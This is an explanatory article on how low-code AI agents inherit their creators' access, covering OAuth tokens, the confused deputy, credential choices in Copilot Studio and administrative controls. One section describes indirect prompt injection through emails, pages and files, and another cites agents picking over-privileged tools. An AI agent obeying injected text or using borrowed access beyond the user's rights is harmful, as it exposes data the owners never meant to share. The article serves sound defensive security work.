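# Permission inheritance in AI agents that non-developers build with low-code tools

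## What a low-code agent is and what it means to run as someone

A low-code agent is an AI agent that a person builds through menus and plain-language instructions, with little or no programming. Office employees can build one in Microsoft Copilot Studio, Google Workspace Studio, Notion, or as a workspace agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The agent might answer colleagues' questions from company documents, send mail or update records, all of which require access to company data. Many agents get that access from the account of their creator, the employee who built them. Anyone who uses or manipulates such an agent may then be able to access what the creator can. Permission inheritance is this passing of access from creator to agent, and through the agent to other people.

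### The parts of an agent

OpenAI's *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* (2026) describes a typical build, in which the user writes no code. A member of a sales team wants a briefing before each customer meeting. She opens the agent builder and types a few sentences asking it to check her Google Calendar for the next day's customer meetings, pull recent notes from SharePoint (Microsoft's document store), search the web for news about each company, write a two- to three-page brief, save it in the team folder and email her a summary. The builder drafts a plan, picks the apps and writes the instructions. She reviews the draft, connects the accounts, tests the agent in a preview, publishes it, sets it to run on weekdays at 4 p.m. and shares it with her colleagues.

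The agent she has built would have much the same parts on any platform. A language model reads requests and produces text. Standing instructions tell the model what the agent is for and how it should behave. Knowledge sources are the documents, sites and databases the model draws on for its answers. Tools let the agent act on other systems; Microsoft's *Tour your agent in Copilot Studio* gives sending emails and modifying database tables as examples. A trigger starts the agent without anyone typing to it, for instance when an email with an attachment arrives or at a scheduled hour. The channel is where people use the agent, such as a website, Microsoft Teams, or a Slack conversation.

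The remaining part is the connection, a stored and authorised link between the agent and another service. A connection can run as the creator, as each user, or as an identity that belongs to the agent, and one agent can mix these. In OpenAI's example, each colleague signs in to her own calendar and mailbox, but a switch labelled "Use for everyone" connects the whole team to SharePoint through one account. OpenAI recommends using a service account (a non-personal account set up for software) for SharePoint and warns that anyone who can run the agent can also use its enabled SharePoint actions through that account. If the creator had signed in to SharePoint as herself, the same switch would have let the team use her access.

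### Connecting a mailbox

Suppose an employee in human resources lends an agent access to her work mailbox. She clicks a button, and a window from the mail provider opens. She signs in so that the provider can verify who she is, which is called authentication. The window then lists the permissions the agent's platform is requesting for her mail, and she grants them, which is called authorisation. The platform receives an access token, never her password. The token is a string of characters that the platform sends with each later request, and the mail server checks it before returning any data.

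Most such windows follow a standard called OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that people used to give outside applications their passwords. The application had to store the password and gained far more access to the account than it needed. The owner could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other application as well. A token avoids these problems because it has a scope (the kinds of data and action it allows) and a lifetime. When it expires, the platform can use a second credential, the refresh token, to get a new one without asking the employee again, so an agent can go on reading her mail at night or while she is on holiday.

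Scopes can be quite narrow. Google offers developers one Gmail scope for viewing messages and settings, another for sending mail on the account holder's behalf, one that shows headers and labels but no message text, and one that covers everything up to permanent deletion. It advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their needs. But these scopes divide access mostly by type of action, and none limits it to a particular folder or sender. An agent that needs to read only job applications still gets a token that can read the whole mailbox, including messages about salary disputes.

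The agent can fetch only what the employee's permissions and the token's scope both allow. Neither limit depends on who is typing to the agent. If a colleague asks the agent a question and the agent searches the mailbox, the mail server receives a valid token for the HR employee's account and returns her messages. To "run as someone" means that the other service applies that person's permissions, whoever made the request.

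### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The one people cite most in this context is least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since a program with few privileges can do little harm when it goes wrong. They added that there are also fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. OpenAI's sales example applies the principle by giving the agent read-only access to calendars and leaving SharePoint's sharing and deletion actions off.

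Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection to be easy enough that people would routinely apply it correctly. This principle, another of their eight, matters as much here and gets less attention. In a low-code tool, a salesperson or an HR officer picks the privileges, and will probably pick whatever makes the agent work.

Least privilege limits how much authority a program holds, but it does not determine on whose behalf the program uses that authority. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, describes how this caused trouble at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. Engineers wanted it to record which language features customers used, so they gave it permission to write files in that directory, which held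 both the statistics file and the billing file. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the company's billing information.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds each one inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in the system directory, but some people had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever another appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when somebody else later granted the compiler a new permission.

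Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A customer would then give the compiler a capability for a particular file instead of the file's name, and could grant only access they already had.

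Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, retells the case and turns it into a definition that fits AI agents. Take a user U, a deputy D, and a privilege (o, r), meaning permission to perform operation o on resource r. A confused deputy occurs when four conditions hold together:

1. U does not have the privilege (o, r).
2. D does have it.
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of that request, D performs o on r.

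An agent with its creator's credentials meets all four conditions of the definition whenever a colleague asks it for a file that only the creator may open. The definition also covers an expenses app that works as intended by writing to a ledger its users cannot see. People often build these tools precisely to lend some of their access, and the harm starts when a request gets more access than the creator meant to lend.

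The compiler held the customer's authority as well as its own, so Tymshare could let it choose which to use. The problem is worse for a low-code agent whose only connection to a database is the creator's, because it has no user's authority to fall back on.

### Credential sharing before AI agents

Office workers were building such deputies before language models were involved. Low-code tools for ordinary apps and automations had spread through large companies by 2022, when *Credential Sharing as a Service* (Bargury, 2022) described how they handled identity. Bargury co-founded Zenity, which sells security controls for low-code software, so he had a commercial interest in the problem, but he explains specifically how it arose. In a large company, a new application may wait weeks for permission to access data because several managers have to approve it. Low-code vendors wanted to remove this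 obstacle, so they had the app's creator sign in once. The app records her token and keeps using it, even when other people run the app. Although tokens of this kind were meant to be short-lived, most services issued them for twelve months, according to Bargury.

The platforms then turned the recorded sign-in into a shareable object called a connection. Bargury describes a connection as a wrapper around a user's token or stored password. A creator could share it with a colleague or the entire organisation, sometimes by ticking one box. On some platforms, sharing an app also shared its connections, without notifying anyone. Bargury compares this to giving away a password. The comparison is reasonable for a connection with full access to a database, but too strong for a token with a narrow scope, which opens only part of the account and which the owner can cancel separately.

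A month later, Bargury (2022) showed the consequences with a case in *Watch Out for User Impersonation in Low-Code/No-Code Apps*. He presents it as a real incident at a multinational consumer company, with some details altered. A customer care employee, whom he calls Jane, built an app that showed colleagues a customer's support history and recent purchases. Her colleagues had no access to the customer database, so she embedded her own signed-in session in the app. As a precaution, she set the app to show each person only the cases assigned to them. Within a month, hundreds of people were using it.

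Then the security team received an alert. Jane's account was pulling many customers' records from addresses all over the company, which looked like someone copying the database. The database logs showed Jane running many queries, with no trace of an app. The company took the app offline, and she rebuilt it to connect to the database as whoever was using it. Two weeks later, the same alert recurred. When Jane shared the original app, the platform had also shared her connection, and several colleagues had found they could use it to query the database directly. They assumed this was intended. The connection gave them access to every customer's records because Jane's limits were built into the app, which they were bypassing. Deleting the connection ended the incident.

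OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, now treats this as a general pattern. Its list for "citizen development", meaning software built by people outside the IT department, began with low-code apps and now also covers AI-assisted coding and AI agents. Account impersonation is second on the list. The leading example is an employee who builds a database viewer that everyone then uses under her name. It comes almost word for word from *LCNC-SEC-01*, the entry in OWASP's older low-code list. Authorisation misuse is third, and includes scopes broader than the task needs and tokens that still work after everyone has forgotten them.

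OWASP's agreement with Bargury is weaker confirmation than it looks because he led the foundation's low-code project and the current list cites both of his articles. Neither OWASP nor Bargury counts how often the pattern occurs, but the mechanism can be established without a survey because it follows from how tokens work.

### What a language model adds

Jane's app ran the same query every time, changing only the customer's name. Creators can still build agents that are nearly as predictable in Copilot Studio, using what Microsoft calls classic orchestration. The creator lays out conversation paths in advance, certain phrases start each path, and a tool runs only where a path calls for it. In generative orchestration, according to Microsoft, the language model reads the request and chooses at runtime which tools and knowledge sources to use and in what order. New agents use generative orchestration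 by default, according to Robinson and Geiszler's Microsoft presentation, *A New Way of Building! Child Agents, Instructions, and Descriptions*.

If an agent follows fixed paths, someone can read through it and list everything it would ever do with the creator's credentials, but when a model chooses the path, the only dependable list is everything the tools and scopes permit. Jane's rule about assigned cases was a setting that the app enforced on every query. If a creator types the same rule into an agent's instructions, it becomes part of the text the model considers, and the model will usually follow it.

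Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its creator or user did not intend. It is direct when the person talking to the agent types it, and indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads. *Inside Copilot Studio*, from the security vendor BeyondTrust, lists web pages, uploaded files and responses from other software among the common carriers of indirect injection, and describes how an email can also carry it.

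Indirect injection lets more people misuse the deputy. The customer who named Tymshare's billing file had an account on the machine, and Jane's colleagues worked for the company, but the author of an email needs neither an account nor a job there. Some agents also run with no user present. Microsoft notes that in Copilot Studio, an agent triggered by an event, such as the arrival of a message, uses only the creator's credentials. A stranger can then both trigger the agent and supply the text it reads, and the agent responds with the creator's access.

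## Whose access the agent uses: creator, user or its own

An agent's connection can run as its creator, as each user or as the agent itself. It is easy to lose track of which applies because a single request involves several parties. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) list four parties that may all be different: the actor that chooses the action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the request. They add that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request.

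An invented example shows how the arrangements differ. Maya manages suppliers and can read 1,200 files in her company's document store. She builds an agent to answer colleagues' questions about supplier contracts, which requires 12 of those files. Ben, who works in facilities, can read 200 of Maya's files, including 5 of the 12, and nothing else in the store. He asks the agent when the cleaning contract expires, and the answer is in one of the 7 files the agent needs but Ben can't open.

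### The creator's credentials

Maya signed in to the document store once, while building the agent, and the platform kept her token. Ben signed in only to the chat tool where he talks to the agent, and that sign-in is never passed to the document store. When the agent looks up the contract, the platform sends the request with Maya's token. The store checks that the token is valid, that its scope covers reading files, and that Maya may open this one. It then returns the contract, and the agent gives Ben the date he asked for. The store's log lists Maya as the person who opened the file.

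According to Microsoft, a Copilot Studio agent that uses maker-provided credentials acts with its creator's access even when someone else is using it. This is the feature's normal behaviour, but the user may not realise whose access the agent is using. *Maker-Identity Inheritance in Low-Code Agents*, an entry in the security vendor Pillar Security's catalogue of risks, gives the example of an employee who inadvertently triggers administrator-level operations through an agent that an administrator built.

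Jane's database logs were misleading in the same way. ReggieM_BCBS (2022) complained in *Power Automate*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, that SharePoint listed an automation's owner as the person who had modified a file, even when someone else had triggered the automation, and that emails went out in the owner's name. An agent's platform may keep its own record that Ben asked a question. But Obsidian Security, another vendor, points out that neither this record nor the other service's log connects his question to the session logged under the creator's name.

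### The user's credentials

Suppose Maya sets the connection to use each user's credentials instead. When Ben asks his question, the agent shows him a sign-in prompt for the document store or uses a session he already has open. The platform now sends a token in Ben's name. The store checks the token's scope and then whether Ben has permission to open the contract. He doesn't, so the store refuses the request and the agent can't give him the date. The log shows the attempt under Ben's name. According to Microsoft, the audit log for most Copilot Studio connections also records that the user acted through an agent.

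Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* recommends delegated access whenever signed-in users work with resources they can already access. The agent then gets only the access that both the user's permissions and the token's scope allow. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls this the effective permission.

The document store ran the same two checks on Maya's token, but the second check covered Maya's rights, even though Ben made the request. Delegated access assumes that the person who signed in is also making the request, and the store cannot detect when an agent breaks that assumption.

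### The agent's own identity

The agent can also have its own account, so neither Maya nor Ben signs in to the document store. An administrator creates the account and grants it permissions, and the platform presents a token in the agent's name. The store checks only what that account may read, regardless of anyone's personal permissions. If the administrator has given the account access to the 12 contract files, Ben gets the date he asked for. The log names the agent, and shows who made the request only if the platform passes that on.

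Whether this is safer than using Maya's account depends on what the administrator grants. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* warns that this kind of access is usually broader than delegated access. In its example, Alice writes a script that emails her team whenever a new document appears in a reporting folder. Once an administrator grants the script the permission it needs to send mail, it can send mail as any user. Administrators can restrict the permission to particular mailboxes, but they have to think of it. An agent with its own identity could easily end up with more access than its creator has.

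The clearest benefit of giving an agent its own identity is that its actions can be traced in the audit log. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, part of Amazon's cloud guidance, recommends dedicated identities for agents. If an agent uses a person's credentials, nobody can tell from the log which of them acted. Investigators also can't tell agents apart when several share one service account. Microsoft has added a type of account for agents to Entra, the directory in which many companies keep their employees' accounts. Organisations can name a person or group as the sponsor accountable for each agent, and Microsoft labels the agent accounts in Entra's audit log.

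The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that most AI agents do not operate under their own identities. Some organisations run them under application identities, others under shared service accounts or an employee's identity.

### Escalation and excess

Ben's question involved a single file. To compare the arrangements across the whole store, let A be the set of files the agent can reach, U the set that the user may read, and T the set that the task needs. Two set differences describe how an agent can have too much access:

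- **Escalation** is A − U, the files that the agent can reach but the user may not read.
- **Excess** is A − T, the files that the agent can reach but the task does not need.

An agent can also have too little access. The shortfall, T − A, is the set of files the task needs but the agent cannot reach. The numbers below are for Maya's agent with Ben as the user.

| Credentials the agent uses | Files it reaches | Escalation | Excess | Shortfall |
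|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,188 | 0 |
| Ben's | 200 | 0 | 195 | 7 |
| Its own, for the 12 task files only | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's, for the 12 task files only | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

When the agent uses Maya's credentials, it gives Ben access to 1,000 files he isn't allowed to read, and 1,188 of the files it can open are unrelated to the task. Using Ben's credentials instead always removes the escalation completely, because the agent can then reach only what Ben can. But it doesn't limit the agent to the files the task needs, so the agent can still open 195 unrelated files.

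Giving Ben's agent access to files that Ben can already open can still add risk, because people leave much of their access unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. The figure for office files may be quite different, but Ben probably opens only a few of his 200 files in a typical week. His agent can search all of them to answer one question, and text in any of them can influence what the model does next. Models also don't reliably choose the least access that will do the job. The same paper cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents picked a more privileged tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

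No row of the table has zeros in all of the last three columns, and no other setting would produce such a row unless Ben's permissions changed. The task needs seven files that Ben isn't allowed to read. Each one adds to the escalation if the agent can read it and to the shortfall if it can't, so the two must total at least seven. Someone with authority over the contracts has to decide whether to give Ben access to the seven files, deliberately let the agent answer from them, or accept that it will fail on some of his questions.

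Counting files is a crude measure because it treats a list of salaries the same as a lunch menu. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how well defences restrict AI agents, weights each unnecessary action by the harm it could do. It also reports under-provision, the share of required actions that a defence blocks, without which a defence that blocked everything would look perfect.

The set T can also change from one request to the next, so it isn't always 12 files. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, defines excess privilege relative to the user's request, so the same action can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another. Ben's question about the cleaning contract needs only one file, so an agent limited to the 12 task files can still reach 11 that it doesn't need.

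The set U becomes harder to define when several people read the answer. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, retells an example from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer puts an agent in a Slack channel, where it runs on the CFO's credentials. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, the agent consults the executive salary schedules, and everyone in the channel learns what the chief executive earns. Kolhe, who works on agent security products at the identity company Okta, argues that the system should determine who will see the answer and retrieve only what all of them are allowed to read.

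By that standard, running an agent with the user's credentials doesn't always prevent escalation. If Ben asks his question in a shared channel and the agent answers there from one of his files, colleagues with less access than Ben will see the answer too.

### A formal definition of the confused deputy

A file in the escalation set does no harm until the agent opens it for someone who may not. At that point the agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define this with a graph of permissions. Its nodes include users, files, databases and the agent itself. R is the set of permitted pairs, so (s₁, s₂) ∈ R means that s₁ may access or influence s₂. Suppose an authenticated user, s_user, starts a task, and the agent takes an action that accesses a resource, s_target. A confused deputy occurs when

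(s_user, s_target) ∉ R but (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R.

In one example, a user asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The agent has access to the HR database but the user doesn't, so the agent becomes a confused deputy if it runs the query. In the table's notation, the database is in A − U.

Gallo's four-condition definition leads to the same verdict on Ben's contract. The two definitions differ over what counts as a permission, which matters for agents that can edit files. Gallo's privileges specify an operation as well as a resource, whereas the pairs in R record only who may access what. Suppose Ben may read a price list but not change it, and the agent changes it for him with Maya's credentials. Gallo's definition covers this case, but the definition from Siu and colleagues misses it unless whoever draws the graph represents reading and editing as separate resources.

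The agent that can reach exactly the 12 task files opens files for Ben that he isn't allowed to read. Like the expenses app, it therefore meets both definitions even when it works as intended.

Siu and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework assumes one agent acting for one authenticated user. Maya's agent involves two people, since Ben asks the questions and Maya's rights determine what he gets. The graph would show her rights as the agent's own, and R would not record that she lent them or that she meant them only for questions about suppliers.

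### Runs with nobody present

The framework also requires a user, but many agents run without one. Suppose Maya wants her agent to check every night for contracts that are about to expire. Nobody is there to sign in when it runs, so the agent can access the document store only if the platform already holds a credential that the store accepts.

According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, if an action in Copilot Studio requires a user to sign in, the agent sends a message asking for credentials and cannot continue without them. When no user is present, the actions therefore need the creator's credentials, as the trigger does. Microsoft warns that scheduled and background agents fail when administrators block those credentials.

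The stored credential does not have to be the creator's. If each employee wanted a nightly summary of her own mail, a platform could keep one token per employee. AWS offers a store that holds tokens separately for each agent and each user, and an agent can reuse a valid token without asking the user to sign in again. This works less well for Maya's nightly check, which serves a whole team, because no single colleague's access is the obvious choice.

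Microsoft recommends giving software its own identity for automated work. It lists the temptation to store credentials and let the app sign in as a person as one sign that a developer needs this. This is harder for someone like Maya because an administrator has to approve the permissions, whereas she can often connect her own account without asking anyone.

People who chat with the agent during the day may also be able to use credentials that Maya stores for the nightly run. Microsoft warns that users of a published agent with an event trigger might be able to get information or perform actions with the author's credentials. If Maya switches the document tool to her own credentials so that the nightly check can run, and the agent uses the same tool during the day, it will also answer Ben's question about the cleaning contract. She could avoid this by building two agents and sharing only the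 one that answers questions.

### Why creators lend their own access

Agents that only answer questions can usually ask each user to sign in, but creators often use their own credentials for these as well. Microsoft (2026) attributes this to convenience during development or testing, and to tools that select the creator's credentials by default. The agent then still runs with the creator's permissions when other people use it after publication.

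Using the creator's account is convenient because it normally has all the access the task needs, so the agent works at once. The blog It Ain't Boring describes repeated attempts to get a tool to run with end-user credentials. The agent kept asking for the connection, even though it appeared to be in order. After a switch to maker-provided credentials, "it just worked".

Testing doesn't correct for this, because the creator is also the first user. If Maya tests her agent with the user's credentials, it signs in as Maya, finds all 12 files and answers every question. Ben is the first user for whom the agent can't find seven of the files, and by then the quickest fix is to switch it to Maya's credentials.

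Sometimes people build an agent because its users lack the access a task requires. Pentyala, who writes about Microsoft's business software, built one that registers people for a running event. It asks for a name, age, email address and mobile number, then adds a row to a table in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database. The runners may have no access to Dataverse, so the agent uses the creator's credentials. Giving every runner access would be more work and might let them see one another's details.

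Using the creator's access is sensible here, mainly because the tool only adds one row to one table and shows the runner only the new record's identifier. The connection behind it allows much more. If the creator later used the same connection for a tool that looks up registrations, a runner could ask for everyone's phone numbers.

Microsoft recommends using the creator's credentials when users' access to the service is implicit or the risk is low, such as when looking up the support team's phone number for a postcode or fetching a weather forecast. It recommends the user's credentials when only certain people may see the data, or when the agent is working on a user's behalf. Maya's contracts count as restricted data if the company deliberately keeps seven of them from Ben. If he lacks access to those seven only because he works in another department, it may be reasonable for the agent to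 tell him an expiry date. Even then, the agent does not need to be connected to the 1,188 other files that Maya can read for this task.

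## Microsoft Copilot Studio: creator credentials and their defaults

In Copilot Studio, the creator chooses for each tool whose access the agent uses. Maya could have her agent search the document store with each user's credentials and send mail with her own. Microsoft calls these options end-user credentials and maker-provided credentials, although some of its pages use the names "User authentication" and "Agent author authentication".

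### How a tool signs in

Most tools reach other services through connectors, ready-made links to products such as SharePoint or Salesforce. The connector determines which actions the agent can take in a service, and a connection supplies the account it uses to take them. Microsoft's *Configure and manage connections* describes a settings page where the creator can see each of an agent's connections, which tools and knowledge sources depend on it, and whether it still works. When a connection expires, someone has to sign in again before the agent can use it.

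If a tool uses the user's credentials, the agent prompts the user to sign in again whenever the token expires or the service revokes it, and users can withdraw their permission when they have finished. If the service supports single sign-on, in which one sign-in covers several products, the agent can instead ask the user for permission to act on their behalf.

Microsoft supports signing in this way in Teams, SharePoint, custom websites and the live chat of its customer service product, but not in mobile apps or on an agent's demonstration website. In Teams, sign-in fails for every user unless someone has configured single sign-on. A creator who wants her agent on an unsupported channel therefore has a practical reason to use her own credentials, even if she understands the risk.

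If the creator selects her own credentials, users never see a sign-in prompt for the service. BeyondTrust gives the example of an agent that answers questions in Slack about tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work. If the agent is available to everyone in Slack, guest subcontractors who normally see only a few channels can ask it about tickets that its creator can read. According to BeyondTrust, an agent can use its creator's credentials for knowledge sources as well as tools.

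According to Microsoft, new agents require a Microsoft sign-in by default, so Copilot Studio can identify Ben when he opens Maya's agent in Teams. Signing in does not change whose access the document tool uses. If a creator turns off this requirement, anyone with the link can use whatever access she has lent the agent.

BeyondTrust found that each agent also registers as an application in Entra, which gives the agent its own identity. But a tool's credentials setting offers only the creator's account or the user's.

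### What "default" means

The word "default" causes confusion in discussions of Copilot Studio because it can mean which options administrators leave open to creators, which option Copilot Studio preselects when someone adds a tool, or whether a warning appears.

According to Microsoft's documentation, creators can set a tool to use either their own credentials or the user's, unless an administrator changes the setting. Creators can therefore let users act with the creator's access through a tool, even if Copilot Studio selects the user's credentials for that tool by default.

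In a February 2026 post on common misconfigurations, Microsoft gives conflicting accounts of which credentials Copilot Studio tools use by default. It says author authentication is the default for certain unnamed tools when explaining why creators lend their access, but says Copilot Studio configures tools to use end-user credentials by default when explaining how to prevent this. Microsoft has reworded the post since May 2026, so the two statements may come from different versions.

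BeyondTrust (2026) says that Copilot Studio "often" preselects the creator's credentials. In a TechNadu interview, *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, BeyondTrust researcher Simon Maxwell-Stewart describes them as the default for a tool's connection, without the qualifier "often".

A question on Microsoft's support forum suggests that the default credential setting may have changed. In *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, Duffy (2026) describes an agent that looked up information in ServiceNow, an IT support system. A few weeks earlier, Copilot Studio had warned him that publishing would use his credentials, and he had agreed, as he intended. By 5 January 2026 the warning had gone, and the agent was asking each of his colleagues for a ServiceNow connection that they didn't have. Eight days later he reported that he had fixed this, with a coworker's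 help, by changing "credentials to use" to maker-provided credentials in the tool's additional details.

His administrator can't have blocked creator credentials, because he could still select them. Most likely, Copilot Studio began to preselect the user's credentials for tools like his around the end of 2025. This is one person's report, though, and he may have set the tool up differently the second time.

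Event triggers are an exception, because in May 2026 Microsoft still limited them to the creator's credentials. Microsoft then announced a new kind of trigger that can run with end users' credentials, with a preview due on 30 July 2026. According to itelio, a site that republishes Microsoft's notices to administrators, triggers that creators had already built in Power Automate, Microsoft's automation tool, would keep working as before.

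Microsoft's statement about end-user credentials therefore probably fits ordinary connector tools added since about the start of 2026. BeyondTrust's "often" may be right for older agents and for the tools Microsoft doesn't name, but Maxwell-Stewart's version is too broad. Microsoft's guidance on choosing credentials doesn't list the default for each type of tool, so a creator has to open the settings of every tool in her agent to find out.

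According to Microsoft's February post, an automatic security scan warns a creator who switches a tool to her own credentials. If Copilot Studio has preselected them, she has nothing to switch, but she should still get the scan warning that Microsoft lists at publication. Creators of agents with event triggers get a separate reminder before they publish. None of these warnings prevents publication, and a creator like Duffy, who wants colleagues to use his access, will probably publish anyway.

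### Blocking creator credentials

Administrators can limit which credentials creators can choose. Copilot Studio belongs to Power Platform, Microsoft's family of low-code products, in which companies divide their apps and agents among separate environments. For each environment or group of environments, an administrator can allow end-user credentials, maker-provided credentials (the creator's own) or both. If an environment belongs to a group, the group's setting overrides its own.

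The block applies to existing agents as well as new ones. Microsoft warns that it switches every tool of every agent in the environment to end-user credentials, and that the change can take a minute to spread. Maya wouldn't have to edit or republish her agent. The next time Ben started a conversation that used the document store, the agent would ask him to sign in, and it could no longer answer his questions about the seven contracts he can't open. Microsoft advises administrators to prepare creators and users before turning on the block.

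The same rule covers connectors, built-in actions and Power Automate flows (automated sequences of steps that an agent can run as a tool). If it didn't cover flows, a creator could get around the block by putting her own connection inside a flow and giving the flow to the agent. With the block on, each user has to sign in to every service the flow connects to.

Microsoft adds that the control blocks any stored credentials, including API keys. An API key is a fixed string that identifies a program to a service, and a whole company may share one. The control therefore seems to rule out some fairly safe arrangements. If Maya replaced her sign-in with a service account that could read only the 12 contract files, the agent would still depend on a credential she had stored. The agent that registers runners for a race would also fail for anyone without access to Dataverse.

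Microsoft describes the control as applying to tools and doesn't mention knowledge sources, which BeyondTrust reports can also use the creator's credentials. An administrator who wants to prevent agents from using their creators' access entirely should also check how each agent's knowledge sources sign in.

When the block is on, each tool call needs a live sign-in from a user, so unattended agents such as Maya's nightly check for expiring contracts stop working. The triggers that run with end users' credentials might eventually fix this, but it isn't clear whether they work where the block is on. Microsoft's page on the control still lists an active user as a requirement for every trigger.

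Because the block applies to whole environments, a company can use it where it shares agents widely and keep unattended agents elsewhere. Microsoft recommends it for sensitive and production environments, especially those whose agents connect to internal systems. Maya's agent that answers Ben's questions would then belong in an environment with the block, and her nightly agent in one without it that few people can use.

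A newer control would block the sharing of such agents but still let their creators use them. According to itelio, it stops people from sharing agents and flows that rely on a creator's credentials, or on system credentials not meant for reuse, with checks when a creator designs, publishes and shares an agent. Maya could presumably keep a private agent that runs with her own access, which the older control would break. The newer control fits the problem more closely, because a creator who is the only one using her access isn't passing it to anyone. Microsoft planned a preview for 24 July 2026, and its *Enforce safe sharing by detecting credential oversharing* (2026) gives September 2026 as the date for full release to customers.

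### A release that kept moving

Microsoft has postponed the full release of the block on creator credentials by almost a year. At its Build conference in May 2025, Microsoft (2025) listed enforced end-user authentication among the features in preview. A later notice, republished by itelio, scheduled a public preview for early August and general availability for the autumn. cloudscout.one's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2025) cites a 27 August notice setting general availability for 19 September. According to itelio, another notice set it for 30 October.

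Microsoft's release plan for April to September 2026 listed 3 September 2025 as the start of the public preview and scheduled general availability for August 2026. A further notice, republished by itelio, gave the date as 25 August and confirmed that the block would be off by default.

Microsoft's roadmap entry for the feature, *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026), still had the status "In development" on 12 August 2026. It is unclear whether Microsoft met its target date later that month. The release plan doesn't show this because Microsoft (2026) stopped maintaining the plan for Copilot Studio in July and moved updates to the roadmap.

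Administrators can turn the block on without waiting for the answer, because Microsoft's documentation already explains how. Microsoft recommends using the block in production even though it is a preview feature, so the delay matters most to companies that avoid preview features there.

### Limiting what a connection can reach

An administrator who leaves creator credentials available can still restrict which services agents use with them, mainly through a data policy that classes each connector as business, non-business or blocked. Creators can't use blocked connectors, and an agent can't combine business and non-business ones. For example, if a company classes SharePoint as business and a social network as non-business, no agent can read files from SharePoint and post them on that network.

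The grouping does less to stop data from leaving through tools the company uses for its own work. Most companies would probably class SharePoint and Outlook as business, and an agent with access to both could read a confidential file and email it to someone outside the company. An administrator could prevent this by blocking the mail connector, but every other agent under the policy would lose it too.

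Data policies can also stop agents from making direct web requests, using event triggers or appearing on particular channels. Another option prevents creators from publishing agents that anyone can use without signing in. Copilot Studio enforces the rules in real time. A creator whose agent breaks a rule sees an error and can't publish, and the agent's users may see errors too.

An administrator can also set a more specific policy that allows only particular SharePoint addresses as knowledge sources. If the supplier contracts had their own SharePoint site, this would keep most of Maya's 1,188 unrelated files out of her agent's knowledge sources. However, Microsoft describes the filter as applying to knowledge sources and web requests, so a SharePoint tool with Maya's credentials might still open the other files.

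None of these rules compares the creator's permissions with the user's. A data policy limits which services the agent can reach, while the choice of credentials determines how much it can reach in each service.

Microsoft has been developing a stricter replacement called advanced connector policies. An administrator lists the connectors and individual actions that creators may use, and Copilot Studio blocks everything else. A company could let agents read records through a connector but not delete them. New connectors stay unavailable until an administrator has reviewed them. The platform checks the list when someone builds an agent and again when the agent runs. The list covers only Microsoft-certified connectors, so companies still need ordinary data policies for the connectors they build themselves.

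These policies reached general availability on 4 June 2026, according to itelio, but Microsoft later disabled them and said it would announce a new date. By 11 November, Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* was recommending them as part of its current controls, so they may be available again, although the post doesn't mention the interruption.

Managed environments are Power Platform environments with extra administrative controls. One of these controls limits how widely creators can share their agents, and it can cap the number of recipients. If an administrator set the cap at 20, Maya's agent could still open all 1,200 files, but at most 20 colleagues could ask it to. Administrators also need managed environments to apply an advanced connector policy across a whole group of environments.

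A related feature, environment routing, places each creator in a personal development environment, where she can test an agent with her own credentials before anyone else depends on it. Companies can then use Microsoft's pipelines to certify finished agents and move them into production, which gives someone a chance to notice a tool that still runs with the creator's credentials.

### Which protections are on from the start

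Maxwell-Stewart told TechNadu that the controls that could contain these agents are usually missing because "they are all opt-in". He listed data policies, managed environments, approval for new environments and auditing of the underlying data. He also said creator credentials were one of the platform's out-of-the-box weaknesses.

His claim about data policies is right in practice, although Microsoft has changed how they work. Administrators once had to run a command before Copilot Studio would enforce them, but Microsoft has removed that step and has enforced data policies for all customers since early 2025. Someone still has to write a policy, though. Until then, every connector is available to every creator, according to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*.

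Advanced connector policies, environment routing and the block on creator credentials do nothing until an administrator turns them on. A company that buys Copilot Studio and changes no settings therefore lets its employees use their own accounts to connect agents to any supported service.

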